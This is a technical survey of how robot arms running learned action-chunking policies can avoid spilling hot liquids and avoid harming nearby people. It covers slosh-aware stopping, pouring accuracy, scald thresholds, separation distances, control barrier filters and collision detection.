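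Small jumps in velocity can add up if they match the rhythm of the liquid's swing. When π0.7 carries out 15 actions at 50 per second before switching to the next chunk, it switches every 0.3 seconds, which is almost exactly one swing of the tea in the example cup. A jump of 2 centimetres per second adds about 2.5° of slosh. Ignoring damping, six such jumps in the same direction would bring the tea to the rim in less than two seconds. Real jumps vary in size and direction, so they would partly cancel, and none of the studies discussed here has measured this effect. Still, the calculation suggests that an integrator should compare the chunk rate with the natural frequency of the liquid in the containers the arm will carry.

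Pauses can also disturb a liquid the robot is carrying. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) describes the usual approach that preceded its method, in which the robot carries out 25 actions and then stops while the network computes more. *FutureRTC* (2026) describes the resulting motion as accurate but stop-and-go, and adds that shorter chunks of actions often make it jerkier. If the robot is carrying a cup of tea, each pause acts like a small emergency stop, and the restart disturbs the liquid again.

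Real-time chunking removes many of these pauses. The network computes the next chunk while the robot moves. It keeps fixed the actions that the robot will carry out during the computation, and fits the later actions to them. The robot still runs out of actions if the new chunk arrives too late. In the real-robot tests in *When to Switch* (2026), this happened on most calls to the policy. A large part of the delay came from capturing the camera images, so speeding up the network alone would not have removed the delay.

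A policy can also learn to spill from its training data. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fetch My Beer*, point out that people who steer an arm remotely add small unintended accelerations that can make a liquid slosh. Behaviour cloning then reproduces the shaky motion along with the useful part. Learning by trial and error would avoid copying the operator's motion, but simulating liquid for millions of attempts takes too much computing time.

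### Training a policy to carry drinks

Li and colleagues avoided both problems by generating all their demonstrations in simulation and discarding any with spills. For each scene, a program proposed ways to grasp the cup. A vision-language model checked an image of each grasp and rejected bad ones, such as those with a finger inside the cup. A motion planner then computed a smooth path to a raised platform.

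Each path had to pass two checks. One, which took less computation, rejected any path that tilted the cup more than 15° from vertical. The other simulated the liquid as particles and rejected paths where it spilled or sloshed too much, which can happen in an upright cup if the arm jerks. The simulation is also needed because 15° is too lenient for a full cup. The example cup spills at 14° even if the arm tilts it slowly.

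The remaining data consisted of 1,200 demonstrations. The policy has two levels, with one network picking the gripper's next important pose, such as the grasp or the placement, and a second generating the movements that lead there. The second network plans in a compressed form and then expands the plan into a chunk of 32 actions.

A run succeeded if the robot grasped the cup, carried it to the platform and placed it there while losing less than 5% of the liquid particles. For successful runs only, Li and colleagues also measured the cup's tilt added up over time, its largest tilt, and the average squared jerk (jerk is the rate of change of acceleration).

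Each policy was tested in 30 trials on a real KUKA arm with glass, plastic and metal cups. None of the policies had been trained on real demonstrations.

| Policy | Success | Largest tilt, successful runs | Mean squared jerk (m²/s⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, fine-tuned on the same demonstrations | 36.7% | 10.6° | 151 |
| Two levels, without compression | 50.0% | 5.9° | 63 |
| Two levels, with compression | 73.3% | 4.0° | 51 |

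The gap to π0.5 is large even for 30 trials, but the gap between the two-level policies is less certain. It is harder to tell how much less the best policy spilled, because the paper counts both missed grasps and spilled drinks as failures and gives no separate count of spills. The paper also defines liquid loss in particles, which exist only in simulation, and does not describe how the researchers measured loss on the real arm.

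The smoothness figures also have a weakness. They leave out failed runs, so a policy that spills most of its drinks can still look steady. In one simulated test with unfamiliar cups and scenes, a version of π0.5 trained on a tenth of the data had the lowest accumulated tilt of all the policies, but it succeeded in only 10% of runs.

The researchers also removed parts of their system one at a time and tested each version on the same unfamiliar cups and scenes. Training without the tilt and liquid checks reduced success from 70% to 54%. Removing temporal ensembling, which averages overlapping action chunks, caused the largest drop, from 70% to 18%.

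Temporal ensembling works because successive chunks overlap, so the policy has usually predicted the action for a given moment several times. If aᵢ is the action that chunk i proposes for that moment, the robot carries out

a = Σ wᵢaᵢ / Σ wᵢ

with weights wᵢ that decay exponentially from one chunk to the next. A disagreement between two chunks then changes the motion gradually instead of all at once. Without the averaging, mean squared jerk rose from 58 to 218 and the largest tilt from 8.6° to 16.4°.

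*A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) reports that simple averaging of chunks can produce paths worse than any single chunk. If one chunk passes a vase on the left and the next passes it on the right, their average goes through the vase. The policy in *Fetch My Beer* may be less prone to this because its upper level has already fixed the target pose, so successive chunks are more likely to follow the same route.

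The averaging that protects the tea also makes the policy slower to avoid people nearby. Suppose the robot averages five predictions with equal weight, and only the newest reflects a hand that has just appeared. The arm then makes only a fifth of the necessary correction at first. The protective stop therefore has to work without averaging.

### Stopping fast without spilling

Hynninen and Kyrki designed a controller that takes over when something triggers an emergency stop. It looks for the quickest stop that keeps the slosh angle below a chosen limit, in their tests 5°. It works as follows:

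1. When the stop begins, the controller assumes that the liquid surface is level relative to the cup. A loop running 1,000 times a second then updates the pendulum's position from the motion of the arm, so the controller needs no sensor in the cup.
2. Twenty times a second, an optimiser takes the cup's velocity, its orientation and the state of the pendulum, and predicts the next two seconds in 40 steps.
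3. It searches for the accelerations and rotations of the cup that minimise a total cost, within the arm's limits on speed and acceleration.
4. A smaller optimisation converts the first step of the result into joint movements that the arm can make.
5. The robot carries out that step, and the optimiser starts again from the new state.

The cost is

Σ (‖v‖² + 0.1‖j‖² + 1000δ)

where v is the cup's velocity, including its rotation, j is the change in acceleration from one step to the next, and δ is the amount by which the slosh exceeds its limit. The velocity term makes the arm stop quickly, and the j term keeps the motion smooth. The factor of 1,000 makes exceeding the slosh limit very costly but still possible, so the controller does not guarantee that nothing spills.

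To solve this in time, the optimiser needs equations without products of unknowns. But a cup that accelerates upwards makes its liquid swing as if gravity were stronger, so the equations multiply the vertical acceleration z̈ by the pendulum's angle θ. Earlier methods often dropped this product, which in effect restricted them to level motion. Hynninen and Kyrki approximate it using the previous solution, marked with the subscript 0:

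z̈θ ≈ z̈₀θ + θ₀z̈ − z̈₀θ₀

The problem becomes a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly and reliably. The controller can therefore also handle an arm that is lifting or lowering the cup.

They tested it on a Franka arm with water in a cylinder 80 millimetres across, the same width as the example cup. They interrupted the same motion at two points and measured the slosh from video. The baseline was the same optimisation without the liquid model.

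| Stopping point | Water depth | Time, with liquid model | Slosh, with liquid model | Time, baseline | Slosh, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 mm | 1.02 s | 5.9° | 0.66 s | 25.1° |
| 1 | 60 mm | 0.99 s | 5.0° | 0.72 s | 26.4° |
| 1 | 100 mm | 0.98 s | 5.3° | 0.72 s | 21.3° |
| 2 | 30 mm | 0.69 s | 6.2° | 0.69 s | 9.6° |
| 2 | 60 mm | 0.68 s | 5.7° | 0.70 s | 8.9° |
| 2 | 100 mm | 0.70 s | 5.0° | 0.69 s | 8.3° |

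At the first point, the liquid model reduced the slosh by at least three quarters but made the stop about 0.3 seconds longer. At the second point, it did not lengthen the stop. The cup's direction of travel probably explains the difference. The cup was moving sideways at 0.34 metres per second at the first point but only 0.16 at the second, where it moved mostly downwards, and braking a vertical motion does not push the liquid against the side of the cup.

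The extra 0.3 seconds matters if someone is in the way. The cup was moving at 0.49 metres per second at the first point. If its speed had fallen evenly, it would have travelled about 24 centimetres with the liquid model and 18 without it. It would have hit a hand 20 centimetres ahead only with the liquid model.

The cup determines how much of that delay is necessary. With 10 millimetres of wall above the water, the example cup would have spilled in the baseline stop at the first point but not at the second, where 8.9° of slosh raises the water by about 6 millimetres. In simulation, stopping times fell steadily as the permitted slosh rose from 1° to 15°. Leaving more wall above the water therefore lets the robot stop sooner without a change to the software.

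An integrator can also avoid the conflict by having the arm slow down in advance. In the pendulum model, the example cup can stop instantly without spilling from a sideways speed of 0.11 metres per second, and the soup bowl from 0.09. The arm needs to move this slowly only while it carries an open, hot container near someone. For a glass of cold water, it makes more sense to brake hard and accept the spill.

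### What the stopping controller takes for granted

The controller assumes that the liquid is at rest relative to the cup when the stop begins. Hynninen and Kyrki ensure this by running the controller on top of a motion planner that avoids sloshing. With a learned policy, the liquid may already be sloshing when someone triggers the stop, because of pauses or joins between action chunks.

They simulated starts with the liquid's surface already tilted. In the less sensitive direction, a starting error of up to 3.3° pushed the slosh less than 1° over the limit, and an error of 5° pushed it 2.6° over. These results are reassuring for small errors, but the six badly timed jumps in the earlier example would leave the liquid at about 15°, three times the largest error they tested.

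A possible remedy is to estimate the liquid's motion continuously, including before the stop begins. Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2026) did this in *Knowing What You Carry* for a simulated pickup truck with a partly filled water tank. Their model estimated the water's state from the truck's recent motion, without a sensor in the tank, and predicted which manoeuvres would bring the truck close to rolling over.

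For a wide tank whose water swung at frequencies that normal driving excites, Zhu and colleagues found that leaving the state of the water out of the prediction doubled the error near the rollover limit. Avoidable unsafe choices also rose from 11 to 15 in 60 decisions, but this difference could be due to chance. The study did not test a robot arm. However, the stopping controller already calculates the pendulum's motion from the arm's motion once a stop begins, so running the same calculation all the time seems a modest extension.

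The controller also needs the right pendulum length. When Hynninen and Kyrki set it 50% too long on the real arm, the slosh reached 7.7°. When they set it 50% too short, the slosh stayed at 3.9° and the stop took 9% longer. An integrator who is unsure of a cup's shape should therefore underestimate the length rather than overestimate it. There may be no simple formula for the length in tapered or rounded mugs.

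Another assumption is that every direction is equally safe. The optimiser may let the arm swerve or tilt the cup to keep the water in, even if that moves the arm towards the person who caused the stop. Hynninen and Kyrki name this as a limitation. The method also needs motor power, so it cannot run during a stop that cuts power immediately.

It would be sensible to limit the careful stop to a fixed time and distance, after which an independent safety function brakes as hard as it can. A fault in the optimiser could then delay the hard stop only by a known amount. The distance from people at which the arm starts to stop has to allow for that delay.

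### Spills while pouring

When a robot pours liquid, its policy has to stop in time, but the right moment is difficult to judge from images. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FlowVLA* that the image and the arm's pose hardly change during steady pouring, so a pour can look the same at 100 grams as at 200.

In one experiment, several policies had to pour 100, 200 or 300 grams of water from a coffee pot. π0.5 finished the task within 10% of the requested amount in 2.9% of attempts, and nearly doubling its demonstrations did not help. ForceVLA, which also senses force, succeeded in 10.7%. In completed runs with a 200-gram target, π0.5 was off by 55 grams on average. The example cup has room for only about 50 millilitres above its normal level, so pouring 55 grams too much would make it overflow.

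FlowVLA estimates the poured amount separately from the movement, using images, joint positions and the force at the wrist. It also predicts how much more will flow out while the arm turns the pot upright, and begins to do so when

poured so far + still to come ≥ amount requested

This raised the share of accurate, completed attempts to 53.7%, with an average error of 13 grams. When the system ignored the liquid still to come, the error rose to 19 grams. Yang and colleagues had to train a new model for each combination of container and liquid. The fast-flowing kettle had the largest relative error.

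Liquid can also miss the cup. In *Robot Pouring*, Maldonado, Krumme and colleagues (2025) ran 6,000 simulated trials to find out why. The arm always poured with the same motion, while the fullness of the source container and the size of the target varied. The width of the target's rim mattered most. When the target's rim was less than 0.8 times as wide as the source's, the probability of a spill was about 90%. The probability fell steeply between 0.8 and 1.1 times the width and was low above that. A fuller source raised the probability from about 20% to 60%.

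Averages like these do not explain a particular spill, so the researchers compared each one with what would probably have happened if a single factor had been different. They treat an observed value x as a cause of the spill, compared with an alternative x′, if

P(spill | x) > P(spill | x′)

with the circumstances that x does not affect held fixed. The method then picks the nearest alternative with a predicted spill probability below 10%. For a narrow target, this might be a slightly wider cup. For a cup that is wide enough but too small, it would be to pour from a less full container.

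In 3,000 new trials, 1,216 ended in a spill. The method found a better rim width for 98% of these, and 89% of the repeat runs with that width succeeded. It found a better fill level for only 59% of the spills, and 87% of those repeat runs succeeded. The simulation used marbles 1.5 centimetres across, which do not splash or run down the outside of a spout as liquids can. The pouring motion also never changed, so the study cannot show whether pouring more slowly would have helped. The result about rim width should carry over to liquids better than the exact percentages.

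### Detecting and measuring a spill

Weighing is the most direct way to measure how much liquid has spilled. Yang and colleagues placed a scale accurate to 0.1 grams under the receiving container, but used it only for training and evaluation. A scale there measures only the liquid that reaches the container, so to find the amount spilled, a tester also has to weigh the source before and after pouring and subtract the amount received from the amount poured.

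A robot can attempt the same with the force sensor in its wrist, but 10 millilitres of water weighs only 0.1 newtons. Accelerating a 0.4-kilogram mug at 1 metre per second squared produces four times that force, and sloshing adds more. When Yang and colleagues used only the change in wrist load to decide when to stop pouring, the average error was 96 grams before calibration and 20 grams after. A robot carrying a drink should therefore weigh the drink at rest before and after the journey, which can reveal a spill only after it has happened.

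Cameras can measure slosh directly. Hynninen and Kyrki marked the resting water level on the outside of the container and filmed the container at 60 frames a second, capturing about 18 frames per swing of the liquid. *Uncertainty-aware Planning with Inaccurate Models for Robotized Liquid Handling* (2025) measured the liquid level to within about 1%, but used dyed water in a transparent container. Neither method works from the side when the container is opaque, such as a china mug of tea.

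In simulation, researchers can count every particle that leaves the cup, but they still have to decide how many make a spill. Maldonado and colleagues recorded a spill if even one marble missed. The example cup could lose 15 millilitres, about a tablespoon, under the 5% rule in *Fetch My Beer*, and the run would still be a success. Losing that much is reasonable for beer, but a tablespoon of freshly brewed tea can burn someone.

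### How badly a spill burns

The severity of a scald depends on the liquid's temperature and how long it touches the skin. *Water Temperature From Hot Water Outlets in a Major Public Hospital* cites measurements by Moritz and Henriques from 1947. In adults, water at 60 °C can cause a second-degree burn after 3 seconds and a third-degree burn, which destroys the full thickness of the skin, after 5 seconds. At 55 °C, a deep second-degree burn takes 20 to 30 seconds, and at 49 °C a second-degree burn takes 9 minutes. Children burn faster. Tea and coffee are often served at 71 to 85 °C, according to *Impact of Very Hot Drink Consumption Habits*.

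Those times assume that the water stays hot, as it does under a running tap, whereas a small spill cools as it spreads. Log (2017), in *Modeling Skin Injury from Hot Spills on Clothing*, calculated what happens when a hot drink lands on a clothed lap. The fabric cools the liquid a little but then holds it against the skin, which prolongs the heating. Blistering burns begin at about 80 to 85 °C if there is just enough liquid to wet the fabric, and at lower temperatures if there is more.

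An integrator can therefore reduce the risk by limiting both the amount spilled and its temperature. A lid reduces the amount that escapes, and letting the tea cool to 60 °C before the arm picks it up makes a small spill much less likely to burn. The restaurant accident in Pocheon shows how serious the injury can be without such measures. The boy's doctors expected him to need a year of outpatient treatment, according to Kim (2026) on the Korean news site iNews24.

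### Rules about where liquid may go

Some spills do damage mainly because of what the liquid lands on. Gu, Cheng and Gao, in *Graph-Fused Vision-Language-Action Models*, describe a safety filter for rules such as not moving liquid over electronics. The system builds a labelled three-dimensional map of the scene from camera images, and a language model infers which combinations of objects, positions and tilts are unsafe. The filter then keeps the arm out of the unsafe region.

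The usual way to do this is to define a margin h, such as the cup's horizontal distance from the edge of the forbidden region, and to require

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α sets how early the filter intervenes. With α = 2 per second, a cup 5 centimetres from the region may approach it at no more than 10 centimetres per second, and it has to slow further as it gets closer. This gradual slowing also suits an open cup, because the filter does not have to brake suddenly at the boundary.

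The same kind of rule could keep hot tea away from laps and from the space above a crawling child. But the filter protects only the region that the language model has marked. If the cameras miss the laptop, or the model mistakes a full mug for an empty one, the filter will let the arm carry the tea over the laptop. A simpler rule, to treat every open container as full and hot, avoids the second error but slows some trips with empty cups.

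## Keeping the arm away from people and detecting a collision

To keep an arm clear of people, the robot has to measure their positions many times a second and start braking early enough, because a hand can cross a café table in less than half a second. A filter can keep tea away from a laptop using a map that is a few seconds old, since the laptop stays where it is.

### How far away the arm has to stop

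Speed and separation monitoring slows or stops the arm before a person comes within reach. Engineers first calculate a protective distance, the smallest gap at which the arm may still move at its present speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) gives it as a sum:

S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the arm's speed towards the person. T_r is the time the system takes to react and T_s is the time the arm takes to brake. The first term is therefore how far the person moves towards the robot before the arm stops. The arm itself travels v_r T_r before it starts to brake and S_s while braking. C allows for how far a body part reaches in before the sensor detects it, and Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.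 According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), ISO's 2025 standard puts the distance formulas in a binding annex.

*Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (Parma, Tonola and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a person approaches at 1.6 metres per second and that the robot reacts in 0.15 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared. It adds a single margin of 25 centimetres. An arm moving at 1 metre per second needs 0.4 seconds to brake, so it stops after 0.55 seconds. In that time the person covers 88 centimetres, and the arm covers 15 centimetres before it starts braking and 20 while it brakes. With the margin, the protective distance is 1.48 metres.

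The same numbers give a speed limit for every distance. The arm may move at about 0.56 metres per second when the person is 1 metre away and at about 0.31 when they are 75 centimetres away. Below 49 centimetres it must stand still. Separation monitoring can therefore protect people who walk past, but an arm that clears cups from in front of seated guests works within that last half metre, where it also needs power and force limiting.

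The distance the arm needs depends heavily on how fast the person is assumed to move. *Distributed Virtual Model Control* uses 0.8 metres per second for people working beside a slow arm, which gives a distance of about 35 centimetres if the arm brakes evenly. The standard ISO 13855 assumes that a body part can move at up to 2.0 metres per second, as Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*. At that speed, the same arm needs 63 centimetres.

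### Measuring where people are

Many robot cells use a laser scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), the scanner monitors an inner protective field and an outer warning field. The arm stops when someone enters the inner field, and its speed rises linearly from zero at the inner boundary to normal at the outer one. If both boundaries come from the distance formula, the arm stays below the permitted speed between them, because the permitted speed rises steeply with distance at first and then flattens.

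A scanner near the floor detects legs, so it misses a seated guest's hand reaching across the table. The integrator therefore has to include arm length in C. If that is 85 centimetres, the protective distance in the first example grows from 1.48 to 2.08 metres, more space than most cafés have around a table.

Cameras can track a person's hand. Parma and colleagues use a stereo camera to locate 18 points on the body, and a combined radar and camera sensor to check the person's position independently. Radar works in poor light but gives less detail about where a hand is.

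The arm, a tray or the person's own back can also hide a hand from the cameras. In *Adaptive Motion Planning via Contact-Based Intent Inference for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a camera missed an obstacle because something blocked its view, and a worker who noticed had to push the arm onto another path. A cautious system would assume that a hidden hand could be anywhere it could have moved to since the camera last detected it. A hand moving at 2.0 metres per second can travel 50 centimetres in a quarter of a second, so even a brief loss of view will often stop the arm.

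Thumm and colleagues try to shrink this region by predicting how the person will move. Their system estimates the positions of 13 body joints from camera images, predicts their positions over the next 0.4 seconds and draws a sphere around each one. It sizes the spheres by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses the prediction errors on recorded motions. Each sphere should contain its joint in 99.99% of cases if new motions resemble the recorded ones. A separate controller lets the arm move only if it can stop before reaching any sphere.

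The median region was 7.6 times smaller than under the 2.0-metre assumption, so the arm has to stop less often. But the estimated upper bound on dangerous failures was about six times higher, at roughly one per million operating hours. That figure assumes a person is in the robot's path for 2.3 minutes of each hour, but a seated guest may be there for most of the hour. Thumm and colleagues also calibrated the spheres on recordings of one person and tested them on recordings of another, which is weak evidence that the spheres would work for customers, who include children and people who stumble.

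When an image looks unfamiliar, Thumm and colleagues' system discards the measured pose and keeps using its earlier prediction. This reduced invalid predictions by 24%, but the statistical guarantee does not cover reused predictions. They also state that a single chain of cameras and software has no backup if it fails, so it could not be certified alone. A scanner or radar that independently triggers a protective stop would provide that backup.

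### How a safety filter changes a command

Separation monitoring only slows the arm. A safety filter can also change its direction. Suppose the gripper has to stay at least 20 centimetres from a hand. If d is the distance between them, the margin is h = d − 0.2, and the filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

This is the condition that kept the tea away from the laptop. The fastest approach it allows is dh/dt = −αh, whose solution is

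h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt)

This margin shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, and any slower approach leaves a larger one. A gripper that starts outside the 20 centimetres therefore stays outside. Engineers call h a control barrier function if there is always an available command that satisfies the condition.

With a moving hand, the condition has to include the hand's velocity. If n is the direction from the hand to the gripper, v the gripper's velocity and v_h the hand's, the distance changes at a rate of n · (v − v_h). The condition becomes

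n · v ≥ n · v_h − α(d − 0.2)

With α = 2 per second and a distance of 50 centimetres, the gap may close at up to 0.6 metres per second. If the hand approaches at 0.4 metres per second, the gripper may approach at up to 0.2. If the hand approaches at 1 metre per second, the gripper must back away at 0.4 or faster.

Many velocities satisfy this, so the filter picks the one closest to the policy's command v_π by minimising

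‖v − v_π‖²

subject to the condition. Say the policy commands 0.4 metres per second towards the hand and 0.3 sideways, while the hand approaches at 0.4. The filter cuts the first component to 0.2 and leaves the sideways motion alone. To protect people from the elbow and forearm too, it needs one such condition for each of many points along the arm, and it solves for joint speeds instead of the gripper's velocity.

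### Filters tested on learned policies

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, cover the whole arm with points and add more for whatever the gripper is holding. They build a three-dimensional map of occupied space from depth sensors. In the free space, they solve Poisson's equation

∇²h = f, with f < 0 and h = 0 on every obstacle

which yields a smooth h that is positive wherever the arm may go, whatever shape the obstacles have. A map with 1-centimetre cells throughout took 262 milliseconds to process. Using 3-centimetre cells, with a finer map only around the task, cut this to 8.5.

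In SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles placed near the target or along the arm's path, the filter reduced π0.5's collisions from 76.9% of runs to 8.8%. Without the extra points for the held object, collisions occurred in 23.3% of runs, so a filter that covers only the robot may not stop a carried knife from hitting something. Task success rose slightly overall because fewer collisions spoiled the task. In one group of tasks, success fell from 49.5% to 39.0%, often because the policy kept trying to pick up an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

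*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) uses a simpler geometric model, with five ellipsoids around the gripper, wrist and forearm and one around the hazard. A vision-language model identifies the hazard at the start, and image tracking then updates its position four times a second. The filter takes only about 2 milliseconds per command on a laptop processor. It does not guard the elbow or upper arm. In 6 of 624 runs in one test, the vision-language model misidentified the hazard and the filter protected a different object.

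A third design always keeps the arm on the policy's path. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025) turn each action chunk into a smooth trajectory. Up to 1,000 times a second, their filter checks whether the arm could follow the trajectory for one more step and still stop before a person moving at the highest assumed speed could reach the arm. If not, the arm carries out the last braking maneuver that passed the check. For tasks that involve touching a person, the check limits the arm's energy on contact instead.

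| Filter | Test | Measure of danger | Without filter | With filter | Task success without | Task success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilkinson and colleagues | Simulation, still obstacles | Runs with a collision | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Agarwal | Simulation, mostly moving hazards | Runs that disturbed the hazard | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Agarwal | Real arm, 16 runs each | Runs that touched the hazard | 11 | 3 | 13 runs | 11 runs |
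| Römer and colleagues | Real arm, close to people or a model face | Time in an unsafe state | 56% | 0% | 79% | 80% |

The 56% figure counts moments when the arm could no longer have stopped, or slowed enough, if the person had made the worst possible move, not actual collisions. The simulated hazards were objects, and Agarwal's moved at 5 centimetres per second, about a thirtieth of the speed Parma and colleagues assume for a person. In a demonstration by Wilkinson and colleagues, a person repeatedly reached towards a real arm, which kept clear and placed two bananas in a bowl, but they report no collision rate.

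Whether the arm should swerve or brake depends on whether it runs a fixed program or a learned policy. Parma and colleagues simulated an arm running a fixed pick-and-place program beside recorded human movements for 15,000 seconds. The arm completed 41 laps when it could only slow down on its path under the distance formula, and 994 with a filter that let it leave the path and also used the person's measured acceleration. Römer and colleagues found that braking worked better for a learned policy sorting blocks beside a person. The policy succeeded in 80% of runs when the filter braked along the path, but in only 43% with a barrier filter that pushed the arm aside. A fixed program can resume from anywhere, but the swerves took the learned policy to positions absent from its demonstrations.

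An arm that brakes along its path cannot go around someone who stays put. *X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts the policy's choices to a safety-checked region around the current joint positions. The reported performance loss is less than half that of earlier safeguards.

### When the filter's guarantee fails

The proof that h stays positive assumes that the filter has the person's true position and velocity. Agarwal's condition leaves out the hazard's velocity. In the example with the hand approaching at 0.4 metres per second, a filter using this condition would let the gripper approach at 0.6 metres per second, so the gap would close at 1 metre per second instead of 0.6. The position can also be out of date. If it updates every quarter of a second, a hand moving at 1.6 metres per second travels 40 centimetres between updates.

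The map can omit a hand that is in plain view. Wilkinson and colleagues have to remove the arm from its own map, so they delete every measured point within a margin of more than 2 centimetres around it. This would also delete a hand already touching the arm. They also clear a box around the target object so that the gripper can reach it. If the object is a cup that a guest is holding, the parts of the guest's fingers inside the box would be cleared too.

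Another assumption is that the arm moves as commanded. An arm travelling at 1 metre per second that brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared travels another 20 centimetres before it stops, which is the whole margin in the example. A soft arm also follows its commands less exactly, so the margin has to include the arm's tracking error in operation.

Sometimes no command satisfies every condition, for example when hands approach from both sides or one hand moves faster than the arm can retreat. In that case, Agarwal's software carries out the policy's original command, which could drive the arm into the person. Parma and colleagues instead brake the arm as hard as the motors allow. Braking is the better choice near people unless the arm is carrying something hot.

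A distance filter also cannot keep contact gentle. Zhang and colleagues explain that the equations of motion change abruptly when the arm touches something, so a single smooth barrier function is often no longer valid.

### Detecting a contact from the joints

If the sensors miss a person, the arm has to detect the contact. Most arms built to work near people can measure or estimate the torque at each joint. A simple method is to calculate the torque the motion should need and attribute any difference from the measured or estimated torque to contact. This requires the joints' acceleration, which is noisy when software derives it from position readings.

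The momentum observer avoids acceleration. *A Modal-Space Formulation for Momentum Observer Contact Estimation* (2025) credits it to a 2003 paper by De Luca and Mattone. De Luca and colleagues (2006) and Haddadin and colleagues (2008) developed it into a method of collision detection and reaction for lightweight arms. The arm's momentum is p = M(q)q̇, where M(q) is its inertia in the current posture and q̇ are the joint speeds. It changes according to

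dp/dt = u + τ_ext

where u collects every torque the model accounts for, such as motor torque and gravity, and τ_ext is the torque from outside contact. The observer calculates a residual

r(t) = K_o [p(t) − p(0) − ∫(u + r) dt]

with a fixed gain K_o. Differentiating this gives

dr/dt = K_o(τ_ext − r)

so the residual follows the outside torque with a short lag. If K_o is 50 per second, it reaches 63% of a steady push after 20 milliseconds. A higher gain shortens the lag but lets through more noise.

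Suppose someone pushes on the robot arm with 20 newtons, half a metre from a joint. This produces a torque of 10 newton-metres at the joint, and with an alarm threshold of 5 newton-metres the observer detects it after 14 milliseconds. The same push 10 centimetres from the joint produces only 2 newton-metres and never triggers the alarm. A person could press there with up to 50 newtons without being detected, so the integrator should check for places near the base where the arm can trap a hand.

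Which joints respond also shows roughly where the contact is, because only joints between the base and the point of contact respond (*Real Time Collision Detection and Identification for Robotic Manipulators*, 2018). Finding the exact point and force is harder. In *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), a contact on a two-joint limb has three unknowns (two force components and a position), but the joints provide only two measurements.

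### Choosing the threshold

Friction, noise and model errors push the residual away from zero even when nothing is touching the arm. *Proprioceptive Robot Collision Detection through Gaussian Process Regression* (2019) describes the usual remedy, which is to run the arm without contact long enough to see how far the residual strays, then set the threshold above that. For a learned policy, those runs should use the policy's own movements, since jumps between action chunks may disturb the residual more than a smooth test path does.

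The weight of an object the policy picks up can also trigger a false collision report. A 1.5-kilogram jug held 70 centimetres from a joint adds about 10 newton-metres of torque, twice the threshold in the example. The robot will report a collision unless its software adds the jug's weight to its model after the jug is lifted. Raising the threshold enough to allow for the heaviest jug would make the robot miss real collisions when its gripper is empty.

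Using one threshold for the whole arm also stops the robot unnecessarily, even when the impact is within the permitted force, as Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) show in *Adaptive Collision Sensitivity for Efficient and Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*. They estimate the force separately for each link from its effective mass, and tested this on an arm covered with touch-sensitive skin. However, when Kirschner and colleagues used a calculated effective mass to set speeds, the arm hit harder than predicted, so thresholds derived this way also need checking with an instrument.

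The peak force in a collision can far exceed the detection threshold. In *Towards Human-Robot Collaboration with Parallel Robots* (2023), a robot with a threshold of 12 newtons struck a flexible traffic cone and detected the contact within 10 milliseconds, but the force reached 80 newtons. When a 10-kilogram arm moving at 0.16 metres per second hits a resting hand, the force peaks after about 18 milliseconds. If detection took 14 milliseconds and braking another 16, the arm would stop only after that peak, so the force of the first impact still depends on the speed limit.

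### Stop, yield or retract

The simplest reaction is to stop and hold position. This suits a brief bump in open space but leaves a clamped finger trapped.

The arm can instead yield, as the parallel robot in the traffic-cone test did by setting its commanded torques to zero once it detected contact. If an arm can fall, its motors must keep supporting its weight, and a person can then push it away with little effort. But if the model used to calculate that support leaves out the weight of the jug in the gripper, the arm will sink, possibly onto the hand it has just released.

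Retracting the arm frees a trapped hand without effort from the person. The safest direction is usually back along the path the arm just travelled, because that space was free a moment ago. Someone may have moved into it since, so the retreat should be short and slow, perhaps a few centimetres, after which the arm can yield. If the gripper is holding an open cup of tea or a knife, even a short jerk backwards can cause a second injury, so the integrator has to choose a reaction that suits the load as well as the contact.

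### Telling a collision from normal work

An arm running a policy that wipes, presses or plugs things in touches its surroundings constantly. A collision threshold of 12 newtons would interrupt the arm even while it tips a box, and a threshold high enough for plugging in a car charger would let it press on a clamped hand with more force than ISO allows.

People also touch robots on purpose. In *Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (2025), the robot treats a force above 20 newtons as a person guiding it by hand if tracking has already shown the hand approaching the gripper. The robot could not identify guidance from force alone, because an arm pressing on someone's wrist can produce the same reading.

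Classifying what the arm has touched is unreliable too. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) warns that many parts of the body are hard enough that a robot can mistake them for objects. Mistaking a person for an object is much worse than the reverse, so the robot should treat an uncertain contact as contact with a person.

Defining where and when contact is allowed is more dependable. *Learning Fast, Tool aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots* (2025) uses one mode in which the tool may touch things and another, for transport, in which no contact is allowed. Any new contact while the arm carries a cup across the table therefore counts as a collision, and the detection threshold can be low.

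During the contact phase, a wrist sensor can measure the force at the tool, and software can subtract the joint torques that this force should cause from the observer's residual. Whatever remains must come from contact elsewhere, such as a person's shoulder against the robot's forearm. Fingers caught between the tool and the workpiece load the sensor just as the workpiece does, so the integrator still has to keep hands out of that gap.

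### Waiting for the end of an action chunk

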